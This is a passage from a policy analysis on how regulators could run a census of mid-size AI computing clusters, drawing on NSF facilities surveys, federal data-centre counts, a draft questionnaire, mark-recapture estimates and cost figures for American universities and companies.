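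A university cluster's many users need instructions, so the university usually has a help page that describes the hardware. It may also ask users to acknowledge the cluster in their papers, and departments sometimes mention their GPUs when they advertise research posts. A regulator can read all of this without the university's help. Students also graduate and leave, so people outside the university soon know about the cluster too.

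A company can limit access to its cluster to a dozen employees who have signed confidentiality agreements, and it can advertise for people with GPU cluster experience without saying that it owns a cluster. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would have authorities monitor where AI researchers work. That could draw attention to a company with a large research team, but it wouldn't reveal how many chips the team had.

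A university laboratory with its own servers is more like the company. A cluster of sixteen H100s may have ten users and no web page. At that size, MIRI rates only sting operations and black market monitoring as very useful to domestic authorities without the owner's cooperation. Neither would find a laboratory that bought two servers legally from Dell.

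## Could a census of mid-size clusters be carried out?

The simplest way to learn about a laboratory's two servers is to ask its university. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) did something close to this in six rounds from fiscal year 2003 to fiscal year 2013, when it added questions about computing to a survey that it sends to research universities every two years. Almost every university replied, but the NSF dropped the questions because the answers left out so much. A new census of universities could avoid the worst of these gaps, probably for a few million dollars. Companies would be harder to count, mainly because there is no list of which ones to ask.

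### What earlier counts achieved

Congress requires the National Science Foundation (NSF) to run the survey, which is mostly about laboratory space, but universities may decline to answer. According to the NSF's *Supporting Statement* for the 2011 and 2013 rounds, the survey went to about 495 institutions, and 95% had responded in 2009. The computing part took an average of one hour and the part on space took 40.

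The National Science Foundation's *FY 2013 Survey of Science and Engineering Research Facilities* was the last to include questions about computing. Universities reported the combined peak speed of their central computing systems, the speed and design of the fastest one, and the number of systems with GPUs or similar chips. They also described their storage, network links and use of cloud computing. The NSF didn't ask how many GPUs they had or which models. It counted only systems of at least 10 teraflops, up from 1 in the previous round, and didn't specify the numerical precision. Even at 64 bits, a single H100 exceeds that minimum several times over.

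The National Science Foundation's *Request for Comments on the Intent to Discontinue Part 2* (2014) explained that computing changed too fast for the survey's questions and that results typically came out 16 months after the fiscal year ended. A bigger problem was that the NSF, to limit the work for universities, asked only about centrally administered systems. More than 20 of the 100 universities with the highest research spending couldn't report their high-performance computing because no central office ran it. At least 15 more reported exceptionally low totals for the same reason. The data were therefore missing or badly incomplete for at least 35 of the top 100, despite the survey's 95% response rate.

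This problem is probably smaller today because many universities have the condominium arrangements that Shu and colleagues describe, which bring laboratories' nodes into a central system. Servers that laboratories run themselves would still be missing.

Two more recent counts used other methods:

| Count | Method | Response | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2003–2013 | Questionnaire every two years | 95% in 2009 | About $1.4 million a round for the whole survey | Systems outside central offices |
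| Australia, 2024 | Template for a conference session | Eight universities and CSIRO | Staff time | Most universities; laboratories' own servers |
| Germany, 2025 | Search of 102 institutions' websites | None needed | Two researchers, within two months | Clusters that nobody describes online |

Besides hardware, the Australian template used by Kitaeff and colleagues covered how busy the machines were, current problems, future plans and lessons learned. Computing managers could use the results to compare themselves with their peers, which may be one reason they took part. The German researchers recorded each cluster's operator, hardware, uses and access rules. They have published the raw data behind *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany*, so a German regulator could start from their list without first surveying operators.

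### How definitions change a total

A census also needs to use the same definition in every round. The US government learned this when it tried to count its own data centres. *Data Center Optimization* (2020), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists agency-reported totals of 432 in 1998, 2,094 in July 2010 and 5,916 in August 2018.

Changing definitions account for part of this rise. An official told Congress, in testimony quoted by Data Center Knowledge, that the 2010 total covered only data centres larger than 500 square feet (46 square metres) that met an industry classification. The White House budget office later told ExecutiveGov that it had expanded the definition to "data centers of all types and sizes", which raised the count. GAO's *Data Center Consolidation* (2016) gives a total of 10,584 for November 2015, but agencies had already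 closed 3,125 of those.

In June 2019 the budget office narrowed the definition of a data centre to purpose-built, physically separate spaces. Under the new definition, agencies had 2,727 data centres at the start of fiscal year 2019, in October 2018. Two months earlier, they had reported more than twice as many. The Environmental Protection Agency closed three facilities as planned, but its official number of closures was zero because none of the three still qualified as a data centre.

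Some of the errors were unrelated to definitions. The 2010 total was nearly double an earlier estimate of 1,100. One explanation, in Federal News Network's *How did the government miscount 1000 data centers* (2010), is that automated tools may have missed servers that cost less than $2,500 or had no network address. GAO also found that only one of the 24 agencies had submitted a complete inventory in the first round, although the budget office had ordered all of them to.

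The United States has also struggled to count its high-containment laboratories, which work with dangerous pathogens. Twelve federal agencies told GAO that none of them was responsible for tracking the total. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) therefore used the number registered with a federal programme for listed pathogens and toxins, which rose from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010. Only laboratories that hold a listed pathogen or toxin have to register, so the count leaves out others with the same safety equipment. The White House science office disputed that the number of laboratories had grown, and a partial list couldn't settle the argument. A register based on training runs, such as the EU's, similarly leaves out clusters that could train a large model but haven't.

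### What to count, and whom to ask

The best unit for the form is probably the chip, recorded building by building. A count of clusters depends on how the boundaries between them are drawn. A count of buildings can combine machines with different owners, and a count by institution doesn't show whether 300 GPUs form one machine or thirty. If the form records how many of each chip model are in each building and how they are connected, the regulator can apply any of these definitions later. It can also recalculate old totals when a definition changes, which the federal data centre counts didn't allow.

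The form should set its minimum as a number of chips, so that respondents don't have to consider numerical precision, and the minimum should be well below the size the regulator cares about. For a census of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, a minimum of eight chips per building would be too high, because seven B300s match sixteen H100s and would go unreported. A minimum of four would leave some room for faster chips.

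American universities are easy to list. The NSF's statistics centre, NCSES, still runs its facilities survey, but without the computing questions. The *Survey of Science and Engineering Research Facilities* (2024) describes a round sent to all 602 institutions that had spent at least $1 million on research in the previous year, and all but 26 responded. At each institution, a coordinator collects answers from several offices, as a count of GPUs would require.

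The NCSES list excludes military institutions and federally funded research centres, including most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. A census would need a separate list for these, and it could miss clusters that involve an institution from each list. For example, Stanford owns Marlowe but SLAC houses it, so each might expect the other to report it.

### A draft questionnaire

The form could be quite short:

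1. Who is answering for the institution? Which departments, hospitals and institutes did that person ask, and which did not reply?
2. Which buildings contain four or more data-centre GPUs or similar AI chips, including chips in storage? Give each building's address and owner.
3. How many chips of each model are in each building? Include the memory version.
4. What is the largest number of these chips that can work on one job, and how fast are the links between their servers?
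5. Who owns the chips, and who operates them? Name any other institution that might also report them.
6. Which chips has the institution sold, scrapped or moved since its last report, and where did they go?
7. How many GPU-hours did its researchers use on outside machines in the past year, and who provided them?
8. How did you count the chips: by looking at them, from the scheduler, from the asset register, from invoices or by estimate?

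The first question deals with the main failure of the NSF survey, because a department that doesn't reply would appear as a gap instead of as zero GPUs. The memory version matters for rules such as MIRI's draft agreement, which limits memory as well as speed. The fifth question should prevent ten universities from each reporting all of Empire AI.

The regulator would have to attach a list of chip models to the census and update the list for every round. It isn't obvious what counts as a data-centre GPU. The Kempner Institute, for instance, has 192 RTX PRO 6000s, a model that Nvidia sells for both servers and workstations.

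None of the questions is about what the chips are computing, which keeps the form short and avoids some of the strongest objections to a register.

### Would institutions have to answer?

A voluntary census would probably work reasonably well for universities, judging by the response to the National Science Foundation (NSF) survey. The NSF gave them a reason to take part by publishing most answers by institution from the 2003 round onwards, partly because universities wanted to compare themselves with others. It kept a few sensitive items confidential. But universities may also have expected the survey to bring them money, since its purpose was to show Congress what facilities they needed. A regulator that might restrict their machines would probably get fewer replies. Even a Japanese ministry that wanted to expand shared computing received replies to its recent questionnaire on the subject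 from only 57% of institutions after a month or two.

Funders could instead make reporting a condition of their grants. The National Institutes of Health already does something similar in biology. Its safety requirements apply to the genetic engineering research it funds, according to GAO. A reporting condition would reach nearly every American research university, but it would add little to existing grant rules unless it covered all of a university's AI chips, including those bought with gifts or fees. It wouldn't reach companies with no federal grants. Withdrawing a university's funding would also be an extreme penalty for forgetting to report one server.

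For companies, the government would probably need to make the census mandatory. The Commerce Department could use its power to compel industrial surveys under the Defense Production Act. Under federal law, nobody has to answer such a survey unless it displays a valid control number from the White House budget office. According to the Federal Register, BIS already had a number for its industrial surveys in 2024 and planned to use it for reports on AI models and clusters. If the Act and the approval are still in force, BIS could probably send out a one-off survey faster than it could write a new regulation. An industrial survey would suit companies that buy Nvidia's chips better than university chemistry departments.

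The rules for listed pathogens are much stricter. GAO reported in 2009 that a laboratory had to register before it could possess one, name a responsible official and pass an FBI background check. Officials normally inspected the laboratory first and could return without notice. Each certificate covered one location for up to three years, and an institution could be fined up to $500,000 per violation. By April 2009, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had referred 48 registered or unregistered entities for possible penalties, and 13 had received fines totalling about $2 million. A compulsory register needs staff to enforce it. Rules this strict would be hard to justify for sixteen GPUs that any American laboratory can legally buy.

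The most practical approach for the United States may be for the NSF to add the questions to its existing survey of universities and for Commerce to use its power to question companies. If universities stopped replying, funders could make answering a condition of their grants.

### How often to count, and who sees the results

MIRI's draft agreement would update its register at least every 90 days. The NSF counted every two years and published 16 months later, so its newest figures could be 40 months old by the time it replaced them. Harvard more than doubled its Kempner cluster in one expansion, so two years between counts is too long. Quarterly forms would mostly repeat the previous answers, though. An annual count would be a sensible compromise. It would be supplemented by a short notice within a month if a building gained or lost more than 100 H100-equivalents.

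The agency that runs the census largely determines who sees the results. The NSF could publish totals for each university, which would help researchers as well as regulators. Commerce would have to keep the answers confidential unless the president decided that withholding them would harm national defence, so the public would probably learn nothing new.

Few people need the clusters' addresses. A university could keep the building-by-building list itself and send the regulator only totals by chip model, with the details available on request. That would make the regulator's file less sensitive, but it would also make it harder for the regulator to check for double counting.

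### Estimating how many clusters are missing

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of the clusters that neither contains. Ecologists use the same method to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If the lists are independent, the share of list B that also appears on list A should be about the same as the share of all clusters that list A contains. Rearranging gives:

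total ≈ (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a website search finds 80 clusters and a search of purchase records finds 50, with 40 in common. The website search found 40 of the 50 clusters in the purchase records, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all clusters, the total is 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. The two searches found 90 different clusters, so about 10 are missing from both.

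The estimate is reliable only if every cluster has a similar chance of appearing on a list. Large, publicly funded machines are more likely to have both a web page and a published purchase record. Suppose the country also has 100 small laboratory clusters that neither search could find. The two lists would still have 80 and 50 entries, with 40 in common, and the formula would still give 100, although the true total would be 200.

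The estimate would still be too low if the lists included a few of the small clusters. If each list had ten of them, with one in common, the totals would be 90 and 60 with 41 in common, and the estimate would rise to only about 132. Estimating the two groups separately would give the right answer in this case, 100 for the large clusters and 10 × 10 ÷ 1 = 100 for the small ones. But the estimate for the small clusters depends on a single match. With two matches it would be 50, and with none there would be no estimate.

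The estimate can also be too high. If the regulator missed four of the 40 matches in the first example, perhaps because one list used the university's name and the other a laboratory's, the estimate would rise from 100 to 111.

The German data show how uncertain a real estimate can be. The website search found 87 clusters, of which 14 were on the Top500, and the Top500 had about 22 German academic systems. The formula gives 87 × 22 ÷ 14, or about 137. But the other eight systems may be national machines, which the study excluded, or separate entries for parts of one cluster. If that explains all eight, the search found every eligible machine on the Top500 and the estimate falls to 87. Neither estimate is much use for counting small clusters, which are too slow for the Top500.

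Epoch AI's database would make a poor second list in most countries, because Epoch AI takes some of its entries from the Top500. The two lists therefore overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimated number of clusters too low. Epoch AI also hides the names of clusters in China, so outsiders can't match them to Top500 entries.

A random audit would be more reliable. The regulator could pick 20 universities at random, search each one thoroughly with its cooperation, and compare the clusters found with those listed on the university's form. If the forms listed 45 of the 60 clusters that the auditors found (again, invented numbers), the census would cover about 75% of clusters. This method would work even if small clusters were harder to find online than large ones, but someone would have to search the buildings in person.

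### How much work would it be?

The effort depends mostly on how far down the organisation the coordinator has to ask. A cluster of 1,000 H100s costs about $44 million, so a university's computing or finance office should know about it. A cluster of 100 might belong to a medical school or a large institute. The coordinator has to ask individual laboratories to find a cluster of 16.

The table gives a rough estimate for American universities. It assumes that:

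- only the 187 R1 universities could have 1,000 H100-equivalents, while the smaller sizes require asking all 602 institutions;
- an R1 university would spend 4, 20 or 100 hours on its answer, depending on the minimum size, and each of the other 415 would spend 4 hours at a minimum of 100 and 15 at a minimum of 16;
- the regulator would spend two hours on each university, eight on checking each cluster, and 40 on each visit;
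- it would visit one cluster in ten, or five if that is more, and each employee would work 1,600 hours a year.

| Minimum size (H100-equivalents) | Universities asked | Hours for universities | Clusters expected | Regulator's staff-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 187 | 750 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 602 | 5,400 | 70 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 602 | 25,000 | 400 | 3.8 |

The cluster counts are little better than guesses. The earlier middle estimate is about 60 H100-equivalents for a typical R1 university, or nearly 120 if purchases since 2024 have doubled it. Perhaps a third of R1 universities would then have a cluster above 100 H100-equivalents. The figure of 400 assumes about two clusters above 16 at each R1 university and a few elsewhere.

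The estimate depends most on the assumption that a full search of an R1 university takes 100 hours. If it took 300, universities would spend 62,000 hours in total instead of 25,000. But 100 hours is already more than the average of 40 that universities spent on the NSF's questions about space, which nearly all of them answered. At $70 an hour, twice what the NSF assumed in 2011, 25,000 hours would cost universities about $1.75 million. Adding the regulator's employees at $200,000 a year each would bring the cost of the census to about $2.5 million, the price of 57 H100s at the earlier estimate of $43,900 each.

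A much smaller census would capture a lot of the computing. UT Austin's Horizon and the newest part of Florida's HiPerGator together have about 11,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third to a half of the middle estimate for all American research universities. Lowering the minimum cluster size from 100 to 16 would mean nearly five times as much work for universities and would add mostly small machines. The extra work is worthwhile only if the regulator, like MIRI, has a reason to care about clusters of 16.

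National laboratories would take less work because there are only a few dozen, and the government owns or funds them. Old federal inventories could also help. According to GAO, the Department of Energy reported 130 data centres at the start of fiscal year 2019, although most of these probably weren't research clusters. The census would be least reliable for secret sites, which a civilian regulator might not be allowed to count.

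A company's finance department probably has a better record of what the company owns than a university has of its laboratories' servers, but the company has less reason to share it. A regulator could ask Nvidia, Dell and other sellers which customers had bought sixteen or more chips, then send the form to those customers. This would still miss resold and smuggled chips. If 2,000 companies each spent ten hours on the form (both figures are invented), they would spend 20,000 hours in total, nearly as much as all universities. In 2024, BIS estimated a much higher figure per company, 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies, or at least 330 hours each, but it mainly wanted to know about their AI models and security.

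### Objections to a register

Most small colleges have nothing to report and could say so in one line, even if they have no staff to fill in a full form. The NSF's minimum of $1 million in research spending already excludes the smallest. The central team that runs the servers for colleges in the National Research Platform could answer for all of them. Large universities with many independent laboratories would have the most work.

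Theft and espionage are a more serious concern. Two servers with sixteen H100s between them weigh about 260 kg and contain about $400,000 worth of chips, and they are often kept in a building with ordinary locks. Thieves could use a stolen copy of the register to find such servers, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose targets for hacking. The register would add almost no risk for a machine like Marlowe, whose location and hardware are on the web, but it would add some for an unadvertised laboratory server, which is a good reason to keep addresses out of the central file.

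Leaving machines off an inventory is also a security risk. When the White House budget office narrowed its definition of a data centre, agencies dropped about 4,500 facilities from their inventories. GAO objected that each was a possible way in for hackers. A laboratory server on a university network poses the same risk if the computing office doesn't know about it.

Researchers may also see a register as a threat to academic freedom. A list of equipment doesn't restrict what anyone studies, and universities already list the equipment they buy with federal grants. The objection would be much stronger if the government later asked for training plans or required permission for particular projects. BIS's 2024 proposal included questions about planned training. Researchers would have some protection if a law limited the census to hardware and required new legislation to add questions about research.

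The NSF's experience supports the objection that the results would soon be out of date. This was partly because the NSF asked about speed and types of system, categories that became outdated. A count of chips by model would stay useful longer, because anyone could convert it to a new measure later. It would still miss chips bought since the last count, so a regulator that needed current figures would depend on the notices between annual counts.

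Like any count of chips, the census wouldn't show how the chips were used. The regulator would need scheduler records or an inspection for that, but the count would still narrow the search. If officials wanted to know who had trained an unexplained model with 10²⁵ FLOP in the past year, they could rule out every cluster below about 320 H100-equivalents, unless several had worked together. They would also know whom to contact about the rest.
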